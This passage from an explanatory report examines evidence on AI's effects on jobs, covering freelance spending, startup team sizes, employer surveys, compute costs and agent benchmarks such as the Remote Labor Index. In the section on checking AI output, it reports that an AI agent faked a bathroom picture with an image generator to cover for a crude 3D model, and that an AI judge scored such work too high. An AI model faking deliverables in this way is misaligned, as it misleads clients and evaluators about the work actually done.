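ChatGPT may not have caused all of this. The study chose businesses that were paying freelancers in early 2022, and many of them would probably have spent less three years later anyway, because the work they had hired for was finished. The heaviest users of freelancers had the most spending to cut. Stevens also notes that their freelance spending was already unusually high at the end of 2021. The top group is described as businesses that put at least three-quarters of their spending into freelancers, and these must be unusual businesses, since the average one put in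 less than 1 percent.

The records leave out people the businesses hired to run their new AI tools, as Stevens acknowledges, so the 3 cents may be too low. This is the only study here that measures spending on people and on compute by the same businesses. Freelance and AI spending together rose from 0.66 to about 3 percent of their total spending, so at most a fifth of the new AI money came out of freelance budgets.

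### When part of a job is exposed

Freelance writing has one main task, while radiology has many. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* to see whether that difference matters in general. They searched online résumés for employees who built AI systems, used a language model to work out what each system did, and measured how closely that matched the tasks of each occupation in the firm.

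Like Schmidt and colleagues, they measure both the average exposure of a job's tasks and how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them. For example, two jobs might each have ten equal tasks. In the first, AI can do 30 percent of every task, while in the second it can do three tasks completely and none of the other seven. Average exposure is 30 percent in both jobs, but the second worker can hand over three tasks and spend the time on the rest, while the first still has to do part of every task.

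Firms that use a lot of AI tend to be large and successful already, which could make it hard to separate AI's effects from the effects of that success. Hampole and colleagues address this by looking at the universities where each firm usually recruits. If the bank State Street hires mostly from Boston University, its rival BNY Mellon hires mostly from Wharton, and Boston University produces more AI graduates, then AI gets cheaper for State Street for reasons unrelated to how well the bank is doing.

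A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of its firm's jobs by about 14.5 percent over five years. The same increase in the concentration of that exposure raised the share by about 7.5 percent. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people overall. Together, these effects nearly cancelled out. Within a firm, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell about 3 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. Across the economy, those highly paid occupations gained slightly because the firms that employ them were growing.

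Some occupations still shrank as a share of employment, with business, financial and engineering jobs falling by almost 2 percent. Food preparation jobs also shrank as a share, although AI hardly affects their tasks, because restaurants rarely adopt AI and so grew more slowly than the firms that did.

These results explain how AI can replace a lot of work without much visible effect on total employment, and they fit Schmidt and colleagues' findings on older patents (three researchers worked on both papers). But firms that adopt AI may grow partly by taking customers from firms that don't. If State Street grows by taking BNY Mellon's customers, bankers as a group gain nothing. The data also end in 2023, when the typical AI system predicted loan defaults or recommended products. Current AI agents can do a much larger share of a job, which raises average exposure and leaves workers fewer unaffected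 tasks to move into.

### What employers report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through the countries' central banks. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 percent of executives said it had not changed the number of people they employed over the past three years. The average reported effect was close to zero in every country, ranging from a loss of 0.14 percent of jobs in Britain to a gain of 0.32 percent in Australia.

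The Census Bureau found similar results in a much larger sample of American businesses. Tabarrok (2026) compares the bureau's two surveys in *AI and Employment*. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent of businesses said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, and 2.6 percent said it had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, even though far more businesses were using AI.

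Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI and 6 percent said they had moved into a role that AI created. Because the poll covered only people with jobs, it missed anyone who lost one to AI and is still looking.

The executives in the four countries expected larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity, which the survey measures as sales per employee, by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs. They therefore expected sales to grow only a little more than half as fast as productivity, which in Bessen's model of the cotton mills corresponds to an elasticity of demand of about 0.5, well below the level at which jobs grow. British firms that expected to shrink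 said that about two-thirds of the cut would come from hiring fewer people, which would again fall hardest on the young. About 3,000 American workers who were asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

Executives have since become less pessimistic. In a new round of the survey in the summer of 2026, 78 percent of firms used AI, and executives again reported almost no net effect on employment, according to Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*. This time they also predicted little net change over the next three years, though the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable because the new round added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. More than 40 percent of firms expected AI to change how many people they employ, but those planning to grow roughly offset those planning to shrink. Both rounds covered only existing companies, and Yotzov and colleagues point out that AI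 may also create jobs at companies that haven't been founded yet.

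## Do AI-native firms hire fewer people, and do new firms make up the difference?

If AI makes it cheaper to start a company, new firms may hire some of the people older firms no longer need. The number depends on how many more companies people start and how many workers each one employs.

### Smaller teams at AI-native startups

An *AI-native firm* is a company built around AI from the start, usually with AI in the product it sells. Gamma, for example, sells software that makes slide presentations. Its customers type in what they want and revise the slides with the software, whereas a design agency needs people to discuss each presentation with the client, design it and revise it. Within two years Gamma had millions of users, $50 million in annual revenue and 30 employees, according to Meyer's *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*.

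In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether AI-native companies usually have small teams. They studied startups that joined Y Combinator, a program that funds and coaches very young companies, between 2020 and 2024. Of these 2,891 startups, 990 labelled themselves AI companies, according to Buteau's summary in *The Rise of the AI Native Firm*. Kim and Koning counted employees from online profiles and compared each AI startup with others in the same industry that joined at about the same time.

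The AI startups had 25 percent fewer employees. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a much bigger gap, with an average of 13 workers at AI startups and 42 at the others, but those raw averages mix startups of different ages and industries. Kim and Koning repeated the analysis on a broader group, tens of thousands of American startups in PitchBook, a database of companies that have raised money from investors. There, the AI startups were only 12 percent smaller.

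If every startup employed 25 percent fewer people, founders would have to start a third more companies to keep the same number of jobs. If every startup employed 12 percent fewer, they would have to start about 14 percent more.

AI-native startups also employ a different mix of workers. In the Y Combinator group, engineers make up a 13 percent larger share of the staff than at other startups, and the share of senior workers is about 20 percent larger. The shares of entry-level workers and managers are each about 15 percent smaller. These firms also have fewer layers of management, possibly because they have fewer junior employees to supervise.

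Investors value the smaller firms about as highly as the larger ones. HCAMag reports that in the PitchBook group, AI startups were worth 76 percent more per employee. Smaller teams can't explain most of that gap, because a firm with the same valuation and 12 percent fewer people is worth only 14 percent more per employee. The rest probably reflects investors' enthusiasm for AI, and valuations are based on expected profits rather than what the staff produces today.

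### AI in the office and AI in the product

Kim and Koning distinguish two ways that AI could make a company smaller. In the *process channel*, employees use tools such as ChatGPT to do their usual work faster. In the *product channel*, the company builds AI into what it sells, so the software does work that employees would otherwise do for each customer.

Kim and Koning measured the process channel by checking whether a startup's job postings named specific AI tools. AI startups named these tools 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming them was not associated with a smaller team after they accounted for other differences. Startups with AI in the product, by contrast, had about 10 fewer employees than comparable firms.

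This makes sense if each sale still needs a person. An agency whose designers work twice as fast can take on more clients, but with enough new clients it still has to hire more designers. Gamma, by contrast, can make another million presentations without hiring anyone, though it has to pay for the compute. In the formula for human work, Gamma's human time per sale is close to zero, so even a huge increase in sales adds few jobs.

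The gap is widest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI-native startups have about 30 percent as many employees as similar firms. In one of Kim and Koning's examples, which Meyer repeats, Legion Health, which offers psychiatric care built on AI, has 28 employees, while Intellect, a mental health company with a network of human therapists, has 446. A single pair is weak evidence, since the two companies may treat very different numbers of patients.

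Job postings are a crude measure of which tools people use at work. A company can use ChatGPT all day without mentioning it in a posting, which could partly explain Kim and Koning's finding about the process channel. They also find that startups selling AI are smaller, but this correlation doesn't establish that a given startup would shrink if it began to sell AI.

### Startups that existed before ChatGPT

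Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, got closer to cause and effect by following companies that existed before ChatGPT. They studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, most of them tiny, averaging 11 employees and about $700,000 in annual sales. For each startup, they calculated the share of employees' tasks that generative AI could do, based on the jobs those employees held just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then compared startups in the same industry and state to see how employment changed through August 2025 at those with higher and lower shares.

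At a fully exposed startup, where AI could do every task, employment fell about 8 percent compared with a startup where AI could do none. Hardly any company is at either extreme. The average exposure was 31 percent, which by the same estimate implies a fall of 2.4 percent, or about a quarter of one job at a company with 11 people. Gupta and colleagues give 3.1 percent for a typical startup, but they assume an exposure of 40.5 percent, which doesn't match the median of 31 percent they report elsewhere.

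The effect varied widely with founders' backgrounds. At full exposure, employment fell about 19 percent if a founder had a computer science degree and 3 to 5 percent if the founders had no technical background. At average exposure, a startup with a computer scientist as a founder lost about 6 percent of its jobs. Programmers probably found it easier to set up the new tools in 2023. If the tools have since become easy enough for anyone to use, startups with other founders may see similar declines, which would increase the average effect.

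Exposed startups shrank in Gupta and colleagues' study, while Kim and Koning found no link between team size and the AI tools that employees use. Gupta and colleagues got similar results after leaving out startups that described their products as AI, so AI in the product can't be the whole explanation. But an effect of 2.4 percent is too small to detect in a sample of a few thousand startups of very different sizes. The two studies are compatible if employees' use of AI tools shrinks a team slightly and AI in the product shrinks it a lot.

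Most of the decline at startups came from people leaving, whereas established firms have mainly cut junior hiring. At fully exposed startups, departures rose by about a quarter and hiring barely changed. The people who left were mostly junior or did hands-on work such as coding and operations. More of them than before went at least six months without a new job, and more took jobs that paid less. They were no more likely to found a company.

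Among startups whose code was on GitHub, fully exposed ones made 64 percent more code contributions, or roughly 15 to 20 percent more at average exposure. Fully exposed startups were also about a fifth more likely to raise venture capital. More code doesn't necessarily mean more sales, and the sales data cover fewer than half of the startups. Still, this looks like a case of companies growing without needing more people.

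### How many new firms, and how many jobs?

To see whether new companies replaced the lost jobs, Gupta and colleagues divided the startup economy into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state, and compared the half more exposed to AI with the less exposed half. After ChatGPT came out, people founded 6 percent more startups in the more exposed markets, and employment at newly founded startups rose 5 percent. Total startup employment, counting old and new startups together, fell 0.5 percent, which is small enough to be chance.

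Venture capital funds contributed to this. Funds that had mostly invested in exposed markets made about 7 percent more first investments, and these were 12 percent smaller. If a founder needs fewer employees to try out an idea, the same money can pay for more attempts.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found much more entry by new firms. They measured each industry's exposure to AI by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for the tasks its workers do. The number of new firms grew over 20 percent more in the more exposed half of industries than in the less exposed half. Applications to the tax authorities from people starting businesses rose only 3.8 percent more, though that measure divides the economy into about 20 broad sectors and includes many businesses that never hire anyone.

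Among startups listed in the investor database Crunchbase, those in exposed industries had about 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year. The average startup had 4.6 employees, so that is roughly one person fewer. More founders in exposed industries were also still working alone then.

Bena and colleagues then used Census Bureau records, which cover nearly all employers, to count jobs. Employment at firms less than two years old rose 7.4 percent in exposed industries compared with other industries, and average earnings there rose about 5 percent. Employment at older firms did not change significantly.

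| | Kim and Koning | Gupta and colleagues | Bena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which firms count as affected by AI? | Those that sell AI | Those whose tasks AI could do | Those in industries whose tasks people do with Claude |
| Size of each firm | 25% smaller, or 12% in the broader sample | 8% smaller at full exposure, 2.4% at average exposure | New firms about 25% smaller |
| Number of new firms | Not measured | 6% more | Over 20% more |
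| Jobs at new firms | Not measured | 5% more | 7.4% more |
| Jobs at older firms too | Not measured | No clear change in startups' total | No clear change at older firms |

In both studies of new firms, the estimates for the number of firms, their size and total employment don't fit together. Bena and colleagues found 20 percent more firms and a 25 percent drop in firm size, which together imply a 10 percent fall in employment, but they found a 7.4 percent rise. Their three estimates come from three different sets of companies. The firm size estimate covers Crunchbase startups, most of them in information technology, while the employment estimate also includes new dental practices and restaurants. Gupta and colleagues found 6 percent more new startups that were 7 percent smaller on average, which implies a slight fall in employment, but employment at new startups rose 5 percent. So the direction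 of these results is more reliable than their exact magnitude.

### Why one study finds more jobs and the other finds no change

Total employment stayed about the same in one study and rose 7 percent in the other. Most of that difference disappears among new firms, where jobs rose 5 percent in the first study and 7.4 percent in the second. The flat total in the first study also includes startups that existed before ChatGPT, which lost about as many jobs as the new firms added.

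Gupta and colleagues also studied a narrower group, companies that hope to attract investors, while Bena and colleagues counted jobs at nearly every kind of new employer. Gupta and colleagues measured exposure by the share of tasks AI is able to do, which averaged about a third. Bena and colleagues used the tasks people actually bring to Claude. By that measure, more than half of all industries had no exposure, so the study more or less compares industries where people use Claude with industries where they don't. The measure includes tasks where Claude helps people as well as tasks where it replaces them, but the results were similar when Bena and colleagues separated the two kinds of task.

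Firms under two years old employ only about 4 percent of American private-sector workers. If the share is the same in an exposed industry, 7.4 percent more jobs at new firms would raise the industry's employment by about 0.3 percent. A 0.3 percent fall at older firms would cancel that gain and would be too small to detect in these data. The finding that older firms had no significant change in employment is therefore compatible with either a small loss or a small gain for the industry as a whole.

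The jobs also go to different people, so they do little to help workers such as junior marketing assistants whose startups no longer need them. Software developers' share of startup employment rose from 6.6 percent to 11.3 percent after generative AI spread, and managers' share rose slightly in the more exposed markets that Gupta and colleagues studied.

Slok linked the record number of new businesses to young graduates founding startups. Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries had usually left companies that were adding staff, and had been earning as much as founders elsewhere. They were also more likely than earlier founders to have held technical jobs. These backgrounds support the idea that AI creates opportunities. But workers who left exposed startups rarely founded companies. Together, the findings suggest that the people starting new firms are mostly not those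 who lost jobs.

### Other reasons for small teams

Carta, whose software tracks who owns shares in startups, has counted employees at thousands of these companies. Neville, Dowd and Steinfeld (2026) report in *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* that companies at Series D, a late fundraising round, averaged 131 employees in 2025, 29 percent fewer than at the peak in 2023. At Series B, an earlier round, the average fell from 53 to 45. The typical startup raising its first outside money has four people.

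They say that the shift "aligns neatly" with ChatGPT's launch. But hiring at these companies peaked in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and by January 2026 it had fallen 65 percent. Investors had given startups enormous amounts of money in 2021, and the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022. Higher rates make investors less willing to wait for profits, so startups had to make their money last. Heather Doshay, a partner at the investment firm SignalFire, said in Carta's *Why startup headcounts are getting smaller* that companies were keeping their teams lean because they didn't know when they could raise money again.

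But interest rates can't easily explain why AI-native startups are smaller than other startups that joined Y Combinator at the same time. AI companies raised money more easily, and Neville and colleagues put AI companies' share of investment on Carta at 54 percent in early 2026. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether tighter funding explained their results by removing every startup that had taken venture capital before ChatGPT, and the job losses were about the same.

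Founders who choose to sell AI may also differ from those who don't. Stan (2026), in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, notes that AI-native firms' hires come disproportionately from elite universities and Silicon Valley. People with such backgrounds might build small teams of expensive engineers whatever they were selling. Startups also choose their own labels at Y Combinator, so some may call themselves AI companies mainly to impress investors. If those are software companies of ordinary size, the true difference between AI-native firms and the rest is larger than 25 percent.

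Some of the missing employees may have been replaced by freelancers or agency staff. Doshay describes startups that ask a product manager to do some of the design work and hire a freelance designer or an agency for the rest. Carta's employee records usually begin when a company's board approves a grant of shares, so most freelancers won't appear in them. Counts based on online profiles may also miss freelancers who list themselves as self-employed. Hiring this way would make companies look smaller without reducing the number of people working for them. However, the spending records that Stevens studied show businesses spending less, at least on freelance marketplaces.

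### Payroll and the compute bill

None of the three startup studies measures what the firms pay for compute. They can show that a startup employs fewer people, but not whether the money it saved went to an AI company, to its owners or to its customers in lower prices.

Among the ordinary startups that Gupta and colleagues studied, total pay fell 8.6 percent at a fully exposed startup. The average startup's annual payroll was about $1.5 million, so a startup with average exposure saved roughly $40,000 a year.

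*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses bills paid through Ramp to compare AI spending with employment at 21,559 American firms. The heaviest spenders on AI grew employment by about 10 percent after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12 percent. Light spenders saw no significant change.

This looks like the opposite of what happened at the exposed startups. But according to Ellison (2026), a firm counted as a heavy spender if it paid roughly $30 or more per employee per month, or $360 a year, which is less than half a percent of a $100,000 salary. Companies that are about to grow may buy AI subscriptions just as they buy more desks, so their plans could explain the 10 percent, rather than the AI. The result is still evidence that a firm can buy some AI and hire more people at the same time.

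At $30 a month for each of 11 employees, a startup would spend about $4,000 a year on AI, a tenth of the $40,000 it saved on pay. That is within the 3 to 30 cents of AI spending per dollar of freelance work that Stevens found. At that price, most of the money these startups saved on junior employees didn't go to compute. It may have gone to the remaining staff, to growth or to making the investors' money last longer.

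For companies that sell AI, compute is a much larger cost, and at the biggest of them it exceeds payroll. According to its leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. Including cash salaries, OpenAI paid its staff about half as much as it paid Microsoft. Some of the payments to Microsoft were a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than charges for compute, but OpenAI also rented computers from other companies.

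If Anthropic paid each of its roughly 5,000 employees $1.5 million a year, its payroll would be $7.5 billion. Its compute commitments, about $800 billion, equal more than a hundred years of that payroll. Anthropic had an operating loss of over $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

Most AI-native startups pay to use other companies' models, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop their own at unusually high cost. Bena and colleagues found that 44 percent of the startups they classified depended heavily on outside AI models, 51 percent depended on them to some extent, and only 1.3 percent built core models or infrastructure. What startups pay for outside models is part of the revenue of companies like Anthropic, and private startups rarely publish these bills. Snyder, who studied 68 young AI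 companies in *AI JD = Actually, It's Just Developers*, suspects that many of them spend more on compute than they save on staff.

### Is revenue per employee really six times higher?

People who expect tiny companies to replace large ones often cite revenue per employee. *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* (2026) gives an average of $3.48 million at AI-native companies, six times the $580,000 at traditional ones. It also estimates that an AI-native company with $10 million in revenue has 15 to 20 employees, or $500,000 to $670,000 per employee. That is far below the average, so a few very large or very fast-growing companies must be pulling it up. In Snyder's group, 65 percent had passed $250,000 per employee, which Snyder considers astounding for companies so young.

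Some companies do reach the high figures for revenue per employee. Lovable, whose software builds websites and apps from written instructions, grew from 45 employees in July 2025 to 146 in March 2026, while its annual revenue rose from $100 million to more than $400 million. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*, calculate that this is $2.74 million per employee. Lovable's staff more than tripled while its revenue quadrupled, so most of the growth in revenue came with growth in jobs.

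But revenue per employee leaves out the cost of compute, so it overstates what a company's own staff produce when much of the revenue goes to an AI supplier. If compute took half of Lovable's revenue, the company would still keep $1.37 million per employee, more than twice the traditional figure of $580,000. Compute would have to take 79 percent of revenue to bring Lovable down to the traditional figure, and 83 percent to do the same to the average of $3.48 million. The real break-even is a little higher, because traditional software companies pay for computing too. The most successful firms would therefore still have high revenue per employee after paying a large compute bill, but not if compute cost more than their entire revenue, as it did at Anthropic until recently.

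The suppliers also employ people. At the earlier estimate of 700 years of work for each $1 billion spent on an AI company's services, Lovable's $200 million compute bill would support about 140 jobs elsewhere, nearly as many as Lovable has. Its $400 million in revenue would then support about 290 jobs in total. A traditional software company with the same revenue would employ about 690 people, not counting its suppliers' employees.

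## What decides whether new work goes to people or to AI agents?

Cheap AI could create jobs by raising demand for existing work or by leading to new kinds of work. Most American workers have job titles that the Census Bureau added after 1940, and AI could bring new occupations too. How many people those occupations employ depends on whether and how soon AI agents can also do the work.

### Why people got the new tasks

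The standard account is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In their theory, new tasks always raise demand for human work and raise the *labor share*, the fraction of national income paid to workers. This follows from their assumption that people have a *comparative advantage* in new tasks. People can have this advantage even in tasks that machines do better. If machines are scarce, their owners use them where they beat people by the widest margin and leave the other tasks to people.

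*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) explains why new tasks might keep up with automation. Companies can spend their research money on automating old tasks or on inventing new ones. When machines take over many tasks, productivity rises more than wages do, so people become cheap to employ. Further automation then saves companies less, and inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable. Automation therefore tends to lead companies to invent new tasks.

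But they warn in a 2018 brief for general readers that new tasks may not arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. They found that in the three decades before their 2019 paper, automation sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks weakened. In their model, machines do every task if they become cheap enough relative to wages.

Power looms, cash machines and telephone switches could not do the new work that followed them, so it was reasonable to assume that people started with an advantage. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is different because its skills are general. An AI that could do all of today's remote work could probably also do new jobs as they arise.

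Suppose a company invents a new service, and on the first day an agent can do for $5 the work a person does in an hour. People will get that work only if they accept less than $5 an hour. Otherwise the new task adds to demand for compute, and the process that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe no longer helps workers.

### Ten years or one

AI will probably learn some new tasks quickly and others slowly. If companies create 100 new tasks a year, and each employs 1,000 people until AI learns to do it, the number of jobs depends on how long that learning takes. If it takes ten years, people are doing 1,000 of these tasks at any time, which employs a million people. If it takes one year, they are doing 100 tasks, which employs only 100,000.

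| New tasks per year | Years each stays with people | Tasks people are doing | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The number of tasks people are doing equals the number that arrive each year times the number of years people keep doing each one. AI may help companies invent tasks faster, but in this example they would have to invent ten times as many each year to make up for the shorter time.

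Even then, all million people would have to change tasks every year. If a task takes six months to learn, a worker in the first row is fully trained for nine and a half of the ten years, but a worker in the last row is fully trained for only half of the single year. Few people would spend two years training for a task that AI will take over after one year.

The change could be hard to notice at first. Suppose AI starts to learn each new task within a year but keeps taking over older tasks at the same pace as before. Companies would still create 100 new tasks a year, so a count of new job titles would not show that the number of people employed in such tasks was falling from a million to 100,000 over about a decade.

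In the past, people often kept a task long after someone had invented a machine for it, as AT&T's telephone operators did.

### How much paid work can agents do?

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index to measure how much real freelance work AI agents can complete by themselves. They collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on Upwork. One client wanted five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another wanted a redesigned bathroom and six furniture layouts for an apartment. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

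An agent gets the client's instructions and files and does the project itself. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent on the index. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By February 2026 the best score was about 4 percent, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They compared the index with two other tests of paid work and expected agents to take the longest to reach the maximum score on the index. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude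 Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest model in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of the rise before July came from better test conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized their drafts. The jump since then seems to come more from a better model, because Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 17.9 percent.

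The agents had probably not seen these projects before, since the descriptions don't appear online. A high score therefore suggests that an agent can do a job it hasn't seen before, at least if the kind of work is familiar. An occupation that nobody has done before would be a harder test.

Agents are not always cheaper than people. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, about a quarter of the average freelancer's price. If it spent the full $150 every time, each success would cost about $950 at a 15.8 percent success rate and about $360 at a 41.3 percent rate. The lower figure is less than the price of the average project but more than that of the typical one, $200. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but these figures leave out the cost of checking which ones failed.

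### What the index leaves out

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that agents can do 41.3 percent of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients (such as tutoring) or working in a team (such as project management), as well as long-term roles with no fixed end. They also left out most legal work, because the files contain personal information, and content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. So the index excludes some of the easiest work for AI as well as some of the hardest.

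Brand and Burnham point out that the agent also gets complete instructions at the start. In most jobs, people learn what a client wants by asking questions and showing drafts, and they know things about the company that nobody puts in the instructions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even very high scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking.

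The time a project takes a person is also a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it. In the July results, agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This makes it hard to guess which new tasks will stay with people.

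### When one agent can take every job

A person who masters a new task can do it for perhaps forty hours a week, so other people have time to learn it and find customers. Once an agent has learned the task, its owner can run as many copies as they can buy compute for.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform chooses winners based on price and reputation, which depends on how well the agent has done similar work.

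When agents could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations won most of the work, especially if all the jobs required the same skill. With one skill, inequality between agents reached 0.70 on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent has everything. With 64 skills, it was 0.24 because agents could specialize.

When the platform published the winning bids, agents undercut one another and prices fell further. The average winning bid was 61 percent of the client's budget, compared with 71 percent when bids stayed secret. The agents also tended to train less. Clients got better results when pay depended on the quality of the work.

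No people take part in this simulated market, and Chiu and colleagues say it is not a forecast. The simulation also leaves out the cost of compute, which in a real market would limit how low an agent can bid. Still, they warn that similar rules could push down pay where people compete with agents. If competition works as it does in the simulation, the price of a new task could fall close to the cost of compute soon after agents learn to do it.

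### What could keep work with people?

Some tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job. A lawyer who has worked with a client for a year knows which terms the client will never accept, and explaining those terms to someone else may take longer than reading the contract. Gans notes, though, that the effect on pay is harder to predict once an employer could realistically automate the whole job.

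Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that agents weaken this protection. Their example is a paralegal whose job looks safe because someone has to decide what to research first and put the results together. An agent can now find the cases, write the memo, check the citations and follow the law firm's style guide without handing anything back. Close ties between tasks then favor the agent, because handing a single task to a person would be awkward. For work done entirely on a computer, the protection comes from the limits of current systems. It should last longer where the worker learns important things from people who would not write them down.

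The law can also require a person to do the work. A doctor has to sign a radiology report, and a judge has to pass a sentence. Gupta and Kumar score judges among the occupations most exposed to AI, but they add that the American constitution protects judges' jobs. Lawmakers can keep such rules however good AI gets, so legal responsibility could be a lasting limit on the work that goes to AI agents.

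Legal liability may not protect many jobs, though. A signature takes seconds, and a company can be liable without having a person do the work. Building owners were still responsible for accidents after they replaced elevator operators with buttons. A rule protects more jobs if it sets how many people must do the work, like the rule that an airliner needs two pilots.

Checking AI output is another task for people, and they currently do it better than AI does. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older AI models. On two newer ones, the AI judge gave scores two to three times too high. One of them had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it actually made was a crude shape. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which the AI judge was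 bad at.

But this is a limit of current systems. Agents are bad at using those programs too, so progress on one problem will probably bring progress on the other. The second AI that criticizes drafts already does some of the checking.

Checking also takes people little time. Each of Mazeika and colleagues' human judges needed 11.4 minutes on average to check a project that had taken a freelancer 29 hours. That is 0.7 percent of the original time for one judge and about 2 percent for three. In the earlier legal example, lawyers' total work did not fall when checking took 2 percent of the old time, but it would fall by half at 0.7 percent. Real clients might need longer, since they don't have a professional's finished version to compare the work with.

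Customers who doubt an agent's quality, as many of Klarna's had reason to, may not trust it with important work, but a good track record can win them over. Chiu and colleagues suspect that if clients could check quality cheaply and perfectly, reputation would stop mattering and agents would compete on price alone. This distrust is therefore probably a limit of current systems. Some customers may want a person even if the agent is just as good, and that preference could last.

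Agents also can't lift a patient or fix a pipe. Gupta and Kumar score AI at 0 out of 1 for strength and 0.10 for manual dexterity. Robot-control software is improving quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. But each robot takes materials and factory time to build, while a company can copy software overnight. The physical limits, like the limits on office work, are limits of current systems, though they will probably take longer to disappear.

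### Jobs looking after AI agents

Gupta and Kumar list 17 new occupations they expect agents to create. Some, such as AI quality reviewer and AI incident manager, involve monitoring agents and dealing with their failures. Others involve redesigning a company's work around agents, directing them in a field such as law or finance, or making sure they follow the rules. Most of these jobs don't require programming. A former paralegal who can spot an invented clause in a contract would be well qualified for several of them.

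Gupta and Kumar estimate that in the San Francisco Bay Area, agents could displace 58,000 to 174,000 workers in office occupations and create 29,000 to 139,000 new jobs. These numbers depend almost entirely on the assumptions that 10 to 30 percent of workers in exposed occupations lose their positions and that new jobs replace 50 to 80 percent of those lost. Gupta and Kumar consider the replacement range plausible based on earlier waves of automation, but because it stays below 100 percent, the result is always a net loss.

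The exposure scores behind the estimates also failed their first test, showing almost no correlation (−0.04) with changes in employment between 2023 and 2024 across 296 combinations of occupation and region. Gupta and Kumar think that was too early for agents to have had much effect. They point to 2025, when employment in finance, law and business support fell slightly while employment in healthcare grew by 3.6 percent. But the American population is aging, so healthcare would probably have grown faster anyway.

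Some of the new jobs exist. In early 2026, the job site Indeed listed about 1,500 U.S. openings for AI reviewers and 1,460 for AI workflow designers. The total is about a tenth of the lowest estimate for new jobs in the Bay Area alone, although openings undercount the people already doing such work.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Gupta and Kumar cite a report by the consulting firm PwC, which found that workers with AI skills earn 56 percent more than their peers. But the AI-related jobs on Upwork, despite their extra hours, offered hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher than similar jobs, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). If few people could do this work, clients would probably have to offer more.

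Many of the 17 occupations may not last long. Gupta and Kumar tie each group to a weakness of current agents, such as inventing court cases or failing without warning when their data changes format. As developers fix these problems, companies will need fewer people to watch for them. Even in Gupta and Kumar's example, one person catches the mistakes of fifty bookkeeping agents.

### Who will learn to create the next tasks?

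Experienced people may be the best at thinking of new tasks, but they got their experience by doing routine work. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. In the model, people start as junior workers and learn from the tasks they do. Once they are skilled enough, they become managers, who use AI to create new tasks.

Cheaper AI has two opposite effects on newcomers' learning. Companies automate more of the entry-level tasks that newcomers learn from, but managers can also use AI to create more tasks for them to learn from.

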